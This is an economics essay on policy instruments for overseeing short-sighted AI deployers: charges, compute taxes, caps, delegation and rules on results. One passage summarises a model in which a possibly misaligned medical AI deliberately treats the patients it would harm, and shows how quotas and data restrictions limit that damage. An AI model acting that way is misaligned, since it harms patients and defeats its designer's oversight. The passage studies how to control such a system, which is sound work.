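A car buyer chooses fuel economy once and then pays for fuel for years. *Optimal Policy Instruments for Externality-Producing Durable Goods Under Time Inconsistency* (Heutel, 2011) models a buyer with present bias, who multiplies all later costs and benefits by β, a number below 1. Burning fuel also harms other people, and economists usually recommend a fuel tax equal to that harm. Heutel proves that no fuel tax alone can produce the best outcome when β is below 1. With the usual tax, the buyer picks a car that burns too much fuel and then drives it too little, because each mile is expensive.

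The difficulty is that the buyer makes two decisions at different times. Present bias doesn't distort the choice of how far to drive, because the driver enjoys the trip and pays for the fuel in the same period. A fuel tax equal to the harm is right for that decision, and a higher one would discourage too much driving. To correct the choice of car, the government needs a second instrument at the time of purchase. This can be a fuel-economy standard or a tax on fuel use per mile, set at

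(1 − β) × the discounted cost of fuel, including the fuel tax, over the car's life.

The charge of 0.36 in the running example has the same form. The short-sighted deployer ignores 47 percent of the overseer's discounted harm of 0.76, so the charge is 0.47 × 0.76 = 0.36.

Heutel also simulated the US car market. The published version, Heutel (2015), *Optimal policy instruments for externality-producing durable goods under present bias*, finds that the best fuel tax, if used alone, is 3 to 30 percent higher than the harm each gallon does. If it is combined with a tax on fuel economy, the fuel tax should about equal the harm, and the fuel-economy tax should raise the price of an average non-hybrid car by $550 to $2,200 relative to an average hybrid. In the simplest simulation from the 2011 version, where buyers count later costs at 70 percent of their value and each gallon does $1.23 of harm,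 the best fuel tax on its own is $1.60 per gallon.

These results get weaker when buyers differ. Even if two people have the same present bias, the one who drives more ignores more future fuel costs, so neither a uniform tax on cars nor a uniform standard is right for both. A standard may do better than a tax in that case. *Environmental policy instruments for investments in backstop technologies under present bias*, by Arnold, Ashour Novirdoust and Theile, generalises Heutel's theory and applies it to buildings.

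In the running example, a single charge of 0.56 corrects both impatience and harm to other people because the deployer makes only one decision. A real AI company also decides before launch how much to spend on making its system safe. By analogy with the car, the overseer would need both a charge on use and a standard or charge that applies to the safety work when the company does it.

### Penalties that nobody pays

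Albers and Kraft (2017) prove in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* that penalties can outperform prohibitions by a factor of up to 1/β, where β is the present-bias parameter. Their unusual measure of performance is the smallest reward, offered at the end of a long project, that keeps a present-biased person going. The designer of the project can forbid some steps or attach penalties to them, and gains nothing from the penalties.

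Their example is a student who must do homework every week, at an effort of 1, until she gives a single presentation, at an effort of 3. She counts later effort at one third of its actual amount. Presenting now feels like 3, while doing homework now and presenting next week feels like 1 + 3/3 = 2, so she postpones the presentation. She reasons the same way every week and ends up doing all the homework.

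To prove that the factor is at most 1/β, let d be the total effort of the easiest way to finish. If the designer forbids everything else, the person never sees more than d of effort ahead, so a reward of d/β, which she counts as d, is always enough. Penalties can only add to the effort she sees, which is at least βd at the start. She counts a reward q as βq, so q must be at least d. Prohibitions therefore never require more than 1/β times the reward that penalties require.

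Albers and Kraft also construct a project that comes as close as one likes to this limit. If β is one half, it has a long route of tiny steps with a total effort of about 8, and a shortcut with an effort of 2 that the person can take at any point. When she reaches the shortcut, its effort is immediate but the reward isn't, so with prohibitions the reward has to be 4. A tiny penalty for entering the shortcut makes her put it off at every step, so she finishes by the long route and pays no penalty. A reward of just over 2 keeps her going, which saves the designer money, but she puts in a total effort of about 8 to earn it.

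This trick wouldn't work on a steadily impatient company, which sticks to its own plan. The overseer also has a different aim, since it wants to restrain the company and usually pays it no reward. Heutel's car buyer and the student both harm themselves, so they might welcome a rule that helps them keep to their plans. An impatient AI company mostly harms other people, so it has good reason to resist one.

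With AI, too, a large enough penalty can have the same effect as any prohibition, so penalties are at least as powerful as caps if the deployer expects to pay them and the overseer allows for the delay.

### Does more expensive compute make AI safer?

A tax on compute raises the price of safety research as well as the price of making AI more capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between the two. Greater performance improves a developer's chance of winning a race, and greater safety reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. With X_p units of compute for performance and X_s for safety, a developer gets

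performance p = B × X_p^β and safety s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ),

where s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. Here β measures how well performance grows with compute and has nothing to do with present bias. A high θ means that more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

If developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. Doubling a developer's compute for both purposes multiplies its odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds fall by 16 percent, so a tax on compute lowers the risk. If θ is 0.5 instead, the odds rise by 19 percent, so a tax raises the risk.

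The developers' rivalry also affects who should pay. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend on safety. A small subsidy may make disaster more likely. The large subsidy's effect also depends on a fixed prize, since a developer that gains from better performance even without rivals would keep pushing for it.

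For many values in the model, a subsidy improves safety more if it goes to the developer that would lose less from a disaster. The subsidy gives this developer a lead, which relieves the pressure on it to cut corners, while its more careful rival cuts fewer corners to catch up. A short-sighted developer resembles one with less to lose because it gives later losses little weight. This suggests that making compute more expensive only for the short-sighted developer could backfire in a race.

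Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them in general. In their model, all developers choose once and at the same time, so the model can't show how they would respond to a tax that arrives early or late.

### What an AI tax could fall on

Governments have begun to consider such taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also discusses taxing the number of computing operations, and supports a proposal by Korinek and Lockwood to tax the tokens (pieces of text) that AI companies sell. The table summarises the main options Faivre and Cen compare.

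| What the government taxes | What the tax covers | How it could miss its target |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or other sales of AI services | Customers' use | It misses most training, and customers may build their own systems |
| Purchases of data-centre compute | Training and use | Large companies can build their own data centres |
| Data centres' electricity and water | All computing on the site | The operator pays first, and computing may move to another state or country |

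A tax on compute weakens as software improves, but less abruptly than a compute quota. If efficiency rises 2.5 times, a charge of 0.36 per unit of compute becomes 0.144 per unit of use. In the running example, the deployer's use is then 0.46, compared with 0.60 under an unchanged quota. A token tax tracks customers' use more closely, but a token from a small chatbot and one from a powerful AI agent may carry very different risks.

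Some proposed taxes would hardly restrain use. A tax on profits leaves the most profitable level of use unchanged if the company can deduct the cost of the harm. Faivre and Cen see such taxes mainly as a way to share the gains from AI or pay for oversight. They add that Congress can pass a tax by a simple majority, while many other AI laws would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

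Ohio's special electricity tariff for large data centres shows how the timing of a payment can weaken its effect. Operators must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contracted for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. If the yearly payments are equal and start now, 12 of them weigh as much as about nine immediate payments for a company with an annual discount factor of 0.95, but only about two for a company with a factor of 0.5. A short-sighted company would therefore be more willing to contract for too much capacity. Once it has signed, it also cannot reduce the capacity payment by using less than 85 percent.

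Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat a tax as a fee for carrying on as before. A charge is meant to work that way when some use is worth the harm, but it is a poor way to prevent something that should never happen. They also consider the probability and cost of a catastrophe too speculative to price well. Charging for the actual damage afterward wouldn't solve this, because a company that has caused a catastrophe probably couldn't pay for it.

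## Which decisions, and how much freedom, should the deployer keep?

An overseer that can't rely on charges must decide which choices to leave to the deployer. Taking a decision away wastes what the deployer knows about its customers, costs and systems, but leaving it with the deployer risks overuse. Economists call this the delegation problem, and much of what they know about it comes from studying sales agents, managers and savers.

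### The impatient salesperson

The owner of a painting usually tells the auction house the lowest price to accept, even though the auctioneer knows the market better. Lazear (2014), in *The Impatient Salesperson and the Delegation of Pricing Authority*, explains that their interests differ because the owner still has the painting if it doesn't sell, while the auctioneer has nothing. This is true even when the auctioneer works on commission, although the price that brings the most expected revenue also brings the most expected commission, whatever the percentage.

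In Lazear's numerical example, a buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the painting is worth 10 to the owner unsold. At a price of R, the chance of a sale is 1 − R/100. The agent wants to maximize R(1 − R/100) and so prefers a price of 50. The owner also counts the expected value of keeping the painting, 10 × R/100, and so prefers a price of 55. If the painting were worth 40 to the owner, the owner's preferred price would rise to 70, while the agent's would stay at 50.

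The agent Lazear calls impatient chooses 50 because the agent ignores what the owner keeps when there is no sale. The agent would choose 50 even if all the money arrived on the same day, so the choice does not come from a low discount factor. The owner could correct this by letting the agent keep the whole price minus 10, but that amounts to selling the painting to the agent, and Lazear notes that such contracts are very rare.

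Lazear cites two studies of estate agents that provide some evidence for the model. Rutherford, Springer and Yavas found that agents sell their own houses for 4.5 percent more than their clients' houses. Levitt and Syverson found that agents leave their own houses on the market about 10 percent longer. Both findings fit the model, but they could also arise because agents don't want to spend more effort on a client's house.

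Owners may still be better off letting the agent set the price if the agent knows enough. Suppose, with invented figures and ignoring the commission and the agent's effort, that buyers' valuations run up to 120 in a good market and up to 80 in a bad one. Both markets are equally likely, and only the agent can tell which it is. An owner who values the painting at 10 and must set one price for both markets should choose 53, which earns 1.0 less on average than with full knowledge. The agent would charge 60 in the good market and 40 in the bad one, while the owner would want 65 and 45. The agent's lower prices cost the owner only 0.26 on average, so the owner should delegate. If the owner values the painting at 40, the agent's low prices cost 4.2 while not knowing the market still costs 1.0, so the owner should keep the decision. The two costs are equal when the owner values the painting at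 about 20.

Owners should therefore delegate more readily when the good is perishable, because an unsold lettuce is worth little to anyone. They can also delegate safely in a competitive market, where the agent can't sell above the market price and has no reason to sell below it. Owners whose time is valuable have another reason to delegate.

How much freedom an agent should have also depends on the agent's own chance of a later sale. Car dealerships often let the sales manager set prices but not the salespeople. If one salesperson loses a customer, a colleague will probably sell the car, and the manager gets credit for that sale but the first salesperson doesn't. In Lazear's example, suppose that effort costs nothing and a second customer is sure to come. An agent who can sell to either customer starts at 62.5 and the owner at 65.1, so the difference falls from 5 to 2.6.

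Research on actual sales forces is mixed. Joseph's *On the Optimality of Delegating Pricing Authority to the Sales Force* reports evidence that firms granting full pricing authority earn less than firms that limit it. Lazear cites one study in which delegation improved performance and another in which delegating either very little or very much reduced profits.

Extending Lazear's argument to AI is an inference, but it suggests that an overseer should keep the decisions where waiting preserves something valuable. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer delay the release to test for another quarter. The wording of a chatbot's answers or the price of a subscription is more like the lettuce, because the company loses little if it decides quickly and has to change its mind. Within a company, a head office could leave launch decisions to a manager who will still answer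 for the product next year, rather than to a team that earns its bonus on launch day. But the argument about competition doesn't carry over, because a race gives an AI company a reason to launch sooner.

### Fixing how many and leaving which

An overseer can also set the total amount of use and let the deployer choose the cases. Fudenberg and Liang study this division in *Friend or Foe* (2026), where a designer (the overseer) hands medical decisions to an AI (the deployer) that may not share the designer's aims.

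Treatment helps some patients and harms others. The designer gains 1 for each patient treatment helps, loses 1 for each one it harms, and gets 0 for each untreated patient. The designer knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which patients. The AI can identify those patients as accurately as its data allow. It wants either what the designer wants or the exact opposite, and the designer doesn't know which. Because treatments are easy to count, the designer fixes the share of each group that will be treated, and the AI chooses the patients.

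In a group where 4/9 of patients would benefit from treatment, suppose the designer sets the treatment rate at 4/9 and gives the AI unlimited data. An aligned AI treats exactly the patients who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9. A misaligned AI treats only patients who would be harmed, for a payoff of −4/9. Without a fixed rate, it could treat all 5/9 who would be harmed, so the limit reduces the damage, but it also reduces the possible gain. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unlimited data, changing the treatment rate can only trade best-case gain for worst-case loss one for one. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore not use the AI at all.

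Restricting the data improves the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose the AI sees only data that could never show a patient's chance of benefiting to be below 1/3, and the designer cuts the treatment rate to 1/6. An aligned AI can still fill every place with a patient who is certain to benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. The other 5/6 of the group would then have a 1/3 chance each, which keeps the group's average at the required 4/9. The worst a misaligned AI can do is pick patients with a 1/3 chance, for a payoff of 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3), or −1/18. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss. A designer who gives the worst case 5/8 of the weight scores 1/36, which is better than the zero from treating nobody.

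The best restriction is asymmetric. In a group that treatment is unlikely to help, the AI should be free to identify patients who would clearly benefit but not those who would clearly suffer. In a group that treatment usually helps, it should be free to identify patients who would clearly suffer but not those who would clearly benefit. The designer should also rely on the AI first where the choice between treating and not treating is closest to even. The table uses the paper's three example groups, and the last column follows from the paper's formulas.

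| Group | Share who would benefit | What the designer does without the AI | Use the AI if the worst case gets less than this weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–39 | 4/9 | Treats nobody | 90% |
| Aged 40–75 | 7/10 | Treats everybody | 71% |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | Treats nobody | 56% |

The oldest group is the hardest to protect. Its members have an average 10 percent chance of benefiting, so no restriction on data can guarantee that a misaligned AI will pick patients with a better chance than that.

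These results depend on knowing how much the data could reveal to the AI, which is difficult when the AI may find patterns that people miss. The model also covers only one round of decisions, so the designer can't test the AI on a few patients first. It doesn't consider an AI that is only partly misaligned.

A short-sighted deployer wants more use than its overseer does, but if all uses do the same harm at the same time, the two agree about which uses are most valuable. The overseer can then safely fix the total amount of use and let the deployer choose the cases. The agreement ends when harms arrive at different times. Suppose two kinds of use bring the same benefit, but one causes harm of 0.8 per unit after one period and the other causes harm of 1 after two. An overseer with a discount factor of 0.95 counts these harms as 0.76 and 0.90, so it prefers the first kind. A deployer with a discount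 factor of 0.5 counts them as 0.40 and 0.25, so it fills its whole quota with the second. An overseer that fixes the total should therefore also set a separate limit for uses whose harm takes longest to appear.

### The best cap on a biased deployer

When the deployer and overseer disagree about how much use there should be, the overseer could still leave some of that choice to the deployer if the deployer knows demand better. In the running example, if demand changes the value of every unit of use by s, the overseer wants use of 0.24 + s and the deployer wants 0.60 + s. The horizon gap therefore gives the deployer a constant upward bias of 0.36.

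Suppose the overseer's ideal level, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the deployer can see it. Without the charge that would correct the bias, the overseer can only decide which levels to allow. It measures each rule by the squared difference between actual use and θ, which is twice the value it loses.

With complete freedom the deployer always chooses θ + 0.36, for a squared error of 0.130. If the overseer instead orders a fixed level, the best order is 0.5 and the average squared error is 1/12, or 0.083. A cap does better than either. Under a cap of c, the deployer chooses θ + 0.36 when that is below c and stops at c otherwise. Writing b for the bias, the average squared error is

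b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The first term comes from low demand, when the deployer chooses freely and overshoots by b. The second comes from the states where it stops at the cap. The derivative of the total with respect to the cap c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b, or 0.64. At that cap, the average squared error is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.067.

A simpler argument gives the same cap. Changing the cap affects only the states in which the deployer stops at it, so the cap should equal the overseer's average ideal in those states. With a cap of 0.64, the deployer stops at the cap whenever θ is above 0.28, and the overseer's average ideal over that range is the midpoint of 0.28 and 1, which is 0.64.

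The deployer therefore chooses freely only when demand is low, which is 28 percent of the time, and even then it sets use too high. The overseer still benefits because use falls when demand does. At high demand the cap is too strict, because an overseer that knew θ was 1 would allow 0.36 more.

A deployer with a larger bias should keep less freedom. The table gives the best cap for deployers that bear all the harm. A fixed order of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.083 for each of these deployers.

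| Deployer's discount factor | Bias | Best cap | How often the deployer chooses freely | Squared error with the cap | Squared error with full freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 52% | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 28% | 0.067 | 0.130 |
| 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 | Never | 0.083 | 0.270 |

Once the bias reaches one half, the overseer gains nothing by giving the deployer freedom. Even at the lowest demand, such a deployer wants at least 0.5, which is the level the overseer would order without knowing demand. A cap of 0.5 therefore has the same effect as an order for 0.5, and a higher cap would only add overuse. In the running example, the bias reaches one half at a discount factor of 0.325. A deployer with a factor of 0.5 that bears only half the harm is also past this threshold, with a bias of 0.56.

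Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, use the same formula for a head office and a regional manager who wants too much capacity. They explain that a cap works well for small conflicts because it stops the manager only when local conditions are very good. They also consider a head office that keeps the decision and asks the manager for advice, which is worthless if the bias is above one quarter. Suppose a deployer with a bias of 0.36 could report only "low" or "high" demand, and reported "low" only when θ was almost zero. The overseer would respond to "low" with use near 0 and to "high" with use near 0.5. But even at the lowest demand the deployer wants 0.36, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0, so it would always report "high". A neutral mediator who hears the deployer and recommends a level to the overseer would reduce the squared error to 0.077, which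 is still worse than the cap.

The cap makes its largest errors at both ends. An audit can correct those at the top, where the deployer has a good case for exceeding the cap. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, show that if audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. The deployer can choose anything up to the cap or, if the cap is much too tight, ask for an audit and get the level the facts justify. In the running example, auditing whenever θ is above 0.84 would remove 0.013 of the cap's 0.067 and require an audit 16 percent of the time. If audits are more expensive, the overseer may prefer to audit only intermediate levels.

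### When a simple cap is the best rule

Instead of capping a choice, an overseer could permit low and high levels but nothing between them, or make high use wasteful. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005) show in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* when a simple cap beats all such alternatives.

In the model, a person divides a sum of money, y, between consumption now, c, and consumption later, k. A shock θ, which nobody else can observe, determines how useful money is now. Before the shock arrives, the person wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the value of consumption in the two periods. When the time comes to choose, temptation shrinks the second term to βW(k), with β below 1. The earlier self acts as the principal and decides which combinations of c and k the later self may choose, but can't use payments or insurance.

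A minimum savings rule caps present consumption, since a person with 100 who must save 40 can spend at most 60 now. Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always gives everyone with a shock above some level the same combination of present consumption and savings. The tempted self with a shock of θ chooses what the earlier self would choose with a shock of θ/β. If the largest possible shock is 1.5 and β is 0.5, a tempted self with a shock of 1 chooses as the earlier self would with a shock of 2. No possible shock would justify that choice, so the earlier self loses nothing by ruling it out.

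The best cap actually starts a little lower than this argument requires. It starts at the shock θₚ for which

θₚ/β = the average of all shocks above θₚ.

This is the same principle as in the running example, where the cap equals the overseer's average ideal among the cases it stops.

The model can be applied to a compute budget that covers two periods. Suppose the benefit in each period is the logarithm of the compute used, multiplied in the first period by a demand shock drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5. With discount factors of 0.95 for the overseer and 0.5 for the deployer, β is 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, and θₚ is 0.54. The best rule lets the deployer use up to 52 percent of the budget in the first period and reserves the rest. Without this cap, the deployer would use 67 percent at average demand. With it, the deployer chooses freely only about 4 percent of the time. If the deployer's discount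 factor were 0.76, β would be 0.8, the cap would rise to 57 percent and the deployer would choose freely half the time.

A simple cap is the best of all these rules only if the probability of a shock doesn't fall too steeply as shocks get larger. With F for the share of shocks below θ and f for their density, the requirement is that

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

keeps rising up to θₚ. In other words, when θ rises by 1 percent, its density must not fall by more than (2 − β)/(1 − β) percent. That limit is about 3 percent for the deployer with a factor of 0.5 and 6 percent for the one with 0.76, so the condition is easier to meet when the two parties nearly agree. It always holds if larger shocks are at least as likely as smaller ones, as in the compute example.

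If the condition fails, Amador and colleagues prove that a minimum-savings rule is never best. The overseer can improve on the cap by removing a range of middle options. For example, it might let the deployer use up to 45 percent of the budget, or between 50 and 57 percent, but nothing in between. A deployer that would have chosen a level in the gap now moves to one of its edges. Where the density falls steeply, most of these deployers are near the lower edge and move down, which the overseer wants. The density could fall steeply for AI if demand is usually ordinary and surges are rare.

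It may also help to attach pure waste to some options, which economists call money burning. For example, an overseer could allow a surge in use now only if the deployer permanently gives up some compute. This hurts both parties but discourages deployers that don't need the surge. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* ruled out money burning when there are only two possible shocks, and for people with the largest shocks. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected both results and showed that it can be optimal even in those cases. An emergency exception that requires the deployer to give something up may therefore be better than an absolute cap.

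Amador and colleagues point out that only the disagreement matters, not its source. They apply the same mathematics to a constitutional cap on spending by a government that likes public spending more than its citizens do. This is close to the case of an overseer and a deployer, although they don't discuss AI. An earlier version of the paper extended the results to several periods, provided each period's shock is independent of the last. Demand for AI has been growing quickly, so an overseer using this rule would have to keep estimating the shocks and adjusting the cap.

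### When the overseer can't say which demand is likely

To calculate these caps, the overseer needs to know how likely each level of demand is. With a new technology it may have little idea. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, keep the constant bias and the squared error but drop the probabilities. The overseer knows only that its ideal is somewhere between 0 and 1, and it wants the smallest possible error in the worst state. (Koh and Sanguanmoo's worst-case argument for speed limits, by contrast, lets the overseer start with its own beliefs about harm.)

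If a fixed rule ever lets the deployer have exactly the level it wants, the squared error in that state is b², where b is the deployer's bias. A rule that never does this must hold use constant, and its squared error in the worst state is at least 1/4. So no fixed rule improves on full freedom when b is below one half, and an overseer limited to fixed rules should order a level of 0.5 when b is above one half.

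A lottery can do better than the best fixed rule. If the bias is exactly one half, for example, the overseer can order 0.25 with probability 1/3 and allow anything from 0.5 to 1 with probability 2/3. The order limits overuse when demand is low, and the range allows more use when demand is high. The worst expected squared error is 3/16, compared with 1/4 for the best fixed rule.

He and colleagues prove that the best rule has a default level, a gap above it that is always off limits, and sometimes a permitted range above the gap. The overseer draws the bottom and top of the range at random. The default is

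b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

or 0.33 for a bias of 0.36, and the gap runs from 0.33 to 0.39. When demand is at its lowest, the deployer wants 0.36. The default and the top of the gap are equally far from that, so it stays at the default. Without the gap it would move up slightly. As demand rises, the deployer becomes willing to jump the gap whenever the lottery allows it.

The next table compares the rules for a bias of 0.36. The averages assume all ideals from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and the lottery's average follows from the paper's formulas.

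| Rule | Average squared error | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full freedom | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Cap of 0.64 | 0.067 | 0.130 |
| Fixed order of 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| Default with a random permitted range | 0.101 | 0.109 |

The lottery reduces the worst error by about a sixth, but if the overseer's ideal is spread evenly, the lottery's average error is 50% larger than the cap's and exceeds even the fixed order's. The cap of 0.64 also has the same worst error as full freedom. An overseer with even a rough idea of demand should probably prefer the cap.

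The lottery would be awkward for an overseer to run in public, but it can take the form of an approval process. The overseer announces the lowest level of expanded use it would consider. The deployer either keeps the default or applies, and an application succeeds with a fixed probability. If it succeeds, the deployer can choose any level within the approved range. This would work only if the deployer couldn't keep applying until it succeeded.

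The rule is more useful when the overseer doesn't know the deployer's horizon. He and colleagues show that if the bias could be anywhere from zero to some limit, the overseer gets the best guarantee by designing the rule for that limit, however bias and demand are related. An overseer that knew only that the deployer's discount factor was between 0.5 and 0.95 would therefore use the same default of 0.33. It would need a good estimate of the largest plausible horizon gap, but not of the actual gap.

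The shape of the rule can change if the bias grows with demand, as it would if harm and demand rose together. He and colleagues find that when the bias is small enough at low demand, the overseer no longer needs a gap. It guarantees the deployer a range of low levels and draws only the cap at random. The deployer then chooses freely when demand is low and little is at stake, and the overseer restricts it only when demand is high, where the two disagree most.

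## Should the rule bind what the deployer does or what follows from it?

A cap restricts a careful deployer as much as a careless one. An overseer could instead let the deployer decide and hold it accountable for the results. Control instruments can apply to inputs, actions or results. A compute quota and a required split of compute restrict inputs, a deployment limit restricts actions, and liability or a fine for an incident applies to results. A charge can apply to any of the three, depending on whether it is on chips, use or damage. A risk ceiling is close to a rule on results, but it limits forecast harm rather than actual harm.

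Inputs are easier to check than results but are less closely tied to harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes this criticism of the EU's AI Act, which relies on compute thresholds for general models and on intended use for other high-risk systems. The risks of an AI agent also depend on its surroundings and on the tools and permissions it gets. Rules on results avoid this problem, but in practice they can become rules on actions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that regulators publish guidance on how to achieve the required result, and a company that followed the guidance but still failed may only have to prevent the failure from happening again. Companies therefore have good reason to follow the guidance whatever result they expect.

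### Why each rule is a threshold

Halac and Yared (2018), in *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules*, compare rules on actions with rules on results when the party being restrained is both biased and better informed. Their main example is a central bank that wants more inflation than society does. The bank chooses how far to expand monetary policy, the economy absorbs some of the expansion, and the rest shows up as inflation. The result is

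π = μ − θ,

where μ is the action and θ is the amount that conditions absorb. The bank has a private forecast of θ, either high or low, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The overseer would like π to be 0 and the bank would like it to be α.

The overseer can't pay the bank to behave. It can only impose punishments of limited severity that hurt them both, such as sanctions or replacing the bank's leaders.

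If punishment depends only on the action, the best rule is a cap at the level the overseer would choose without a forecast, with the full punishment for exceeding it. The overseer could allow more when the forecast is favourable, but a bank with an unfavourable forecast would then claim to have a favourable one. To discourage that, the overseer would have to attach some punishment to the higher action even when conditions justified the action. When the bias is at least as large as the gap between the two forecasts, the loss from that punishment exceeds the gain from the flexibility. Enforcing the cap causes no such loss, because a breach is visible and the bank never commits one.

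If punishment depends only on the result, the best rule is again a threshold, but for a different reason. A very high result is stronger evidence of excessive action than a slightly high one, so the overseer gets the most deterrence by saving the full punishment for the highest results. The bank then aims for a result of κ, somewhere between 0 and α, and the best threshold is κ + σ²/κ. The value of κ comes from

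α − κ = P × f,

where P is the size of the punishment and f is the probability density of the result at the threshold. The left side is what the bank gains from a little more action, and the right side is the extra punishment it risks.

Even a bank that aims at κ sometimes crosses the threshold through bad luck, and the overseer shares the loss. The overseer could bring κ closer to zero with a stricter threshold, but would then have to punish more often.

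### How much the deployer has to know

The cap doesn't use the bank's forecast, so its value doesn't depend on the forecast's accuracy, whereas a rule on results works better as the forecast improves. With a perfect forecast, the bank hits the target every time and is never punished. If the forecast is useless, the bank gains nothing from its freedom, and the overseer bears the harm of punishments that a cap would have avoided. Halac and Yared prove that rules on results do better when forecast error is below a single cutoff, σ*. A larger bias lowers the cutoff and a harsher punishment raises it.

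Applying this to AI companies is an inference, but the running example fits the formulas closely. The deployer prefers 0.36 more use than the overseer, so α is 0.36. Suppose the overseer's ideal varies with conditions, with a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that the harshest punishment lowers each party's payoff by 0.6, about 20 times what the overseer gains from the best cap in one period.

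With a cap of 0.24, the overseer loses 0.005 per period compared with having full information. With a rule on results, the overseer loses only 0.0026 if the deployer's forecast error is 0.02. The deployer then overshoots by less than 0.01, and punishment occurs in 0.4 percent of periods. If the error is 0.06, punishment is three times as frequent and the overseer loses 0.0099, about twice as much as with the cap.

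The table shows how much of the variance in conditions the deployer must be able to foresee before a rule on results beats the cap. The last column extends Halac and Yared's model by adding a one-period delay between use and punishment, so the deployer discounts the punishment.

| Deployer's discount factor | Bias | Share to foresee if punishment is immediate | Share to foresee if punishment comes one period later |
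|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 71% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 88% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 94% | 99% |

A more short-sighted deployer gains more from each extra unit of use, so the overseer must set a stricter threshold, and bad luck then triggers punishment more often. The cap avoids this because it works the same way for all three deployers. For a very short-sighted deployer, a rule on results is therefore better than the cap only if the deployer can predict almost everything that will happen.

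The published version, Halac and Yared (2022), *Instrument-Based versus Target-Based Rules*, models a central bank that can't commit to its policy, and finds that rules on results become less attractive as the commitment problem gets worse. In Columbia Business School's *The Fed and Interest Rates*, Yared says that an independent, credible central bank should follow an inflation target, while one under political pressure may do better with a fixed exchange rate. A steadily impatient AI company resembles the bank under political pressure because its preferred action is far from the one its overseer wants, even though it has no trouble keeping to its own plans.

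The comparison assumes that punishing the deployer also hurts the overseer. If a punishment hurts only the deployer, as a fine might, both kinds of rule can remove the effect of the bias without hurting the overseer. Suspending an AI system that hospitals rely on is closer to the model, because it hurts patients too. The overseer also has to know how short-sighted the deployer is to set the threshold for results. If it doesn't, that is another reason to prefer a cap.

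### A cap that good results can raise

An overseer that sees both the action and the result can combine the two rules. In Halac and Yared's best combination, the deployer can always act up to a lower limit and gets the full punishment for exceeding an upper one. Between the two limits, the overseer punishes it only if the result is bad. This hybrid gives the deployer more freedom than a plain cap and requires fewer punishments than a rule on results alone.

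In monetary policy, the hybrid would require a central bank to follow an interest-rate formula in normal times and relax the formula as long as inflation stayed on target. Utah's acne-cream pilot works similarly, with doctors checking fewer of the AI's prescriptions once they agree with at least 95 percent of them.

The numbers in this version of the running example are invented. Suppose each unit of use causes harm of 0.6 if the deployer's safeguards work and 1.0 if they don't. The two cases are equally likely, and only the deployer knows which one holds. The overseer wants use of 0.43 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, while the deployer wants 0.70 and 0.50. A plain cap of 0.24 gives the overseer an average payoff of 0.029.

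Under the hybrid, a deployer that goes above the lower limit agrees to have its incidents counted. If the count crosses a threshold, the overseer suspends the system in the next period, with the same loss to both parties. When the safeguards don't work, the count crosses the threshold 80 percent of the time. It may also cross the threshold when they do work, which is a false alarm. The table shows the best limits and the smallest suspension that keeps a deployer whose safeguards don't work at the lower limit.

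| Chance of a false alarm | Lower limit | Upper limit | Cost of a suspension to each party | Net value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.247 | 0.047 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.155 | 0.038 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.094 | 0.032 |
| 31% or more | 0.24 | 0.24 | None | 0.029 |

In the second row, a deployer with bad safeguards would gain 0.062 by going from 0.14 to 0.41. It faces an 80 percent chance of suspension and counts next period's losses at half, so the suspension has to cause a loss of 0.062/(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.155, to offset the gain. A deployer with good safeguards accepts the small risk of a false alarm because the extra use is worth more to it.

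As false alarms become more common, the overseer has to move the two limits closer together. The limits meet at a false-alarm rate of 31 percent, and the hybrid becomes a plain cap. For a deployer with a discount factor of 0.3, they meet at only 10 percent, because it is more tempted by the upper limit and less worried about a suspension. If the incident count caught bad safeguards only 40 percent of the time, the limits for a deployer with a factor of 0.5 would meet at 15 percent.

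### When results are rare, late or irreversible

A measure can have low error rates when the results it counts are frequent, but a small sample will probably miss rare ones. Suppose an overseer applies Utah's 95 percent standard to 100 patients. An AI that doctors would agree with 97 percent of the time has an 8 percent chance of failing, and one they would agree with 90 percent of the time has a 6 percent chance of passing. But if the AI also caused a serious injury once in 10,000 prescriptions, there would be a 99 percent chance of seeing no such injury among the 100 patients.

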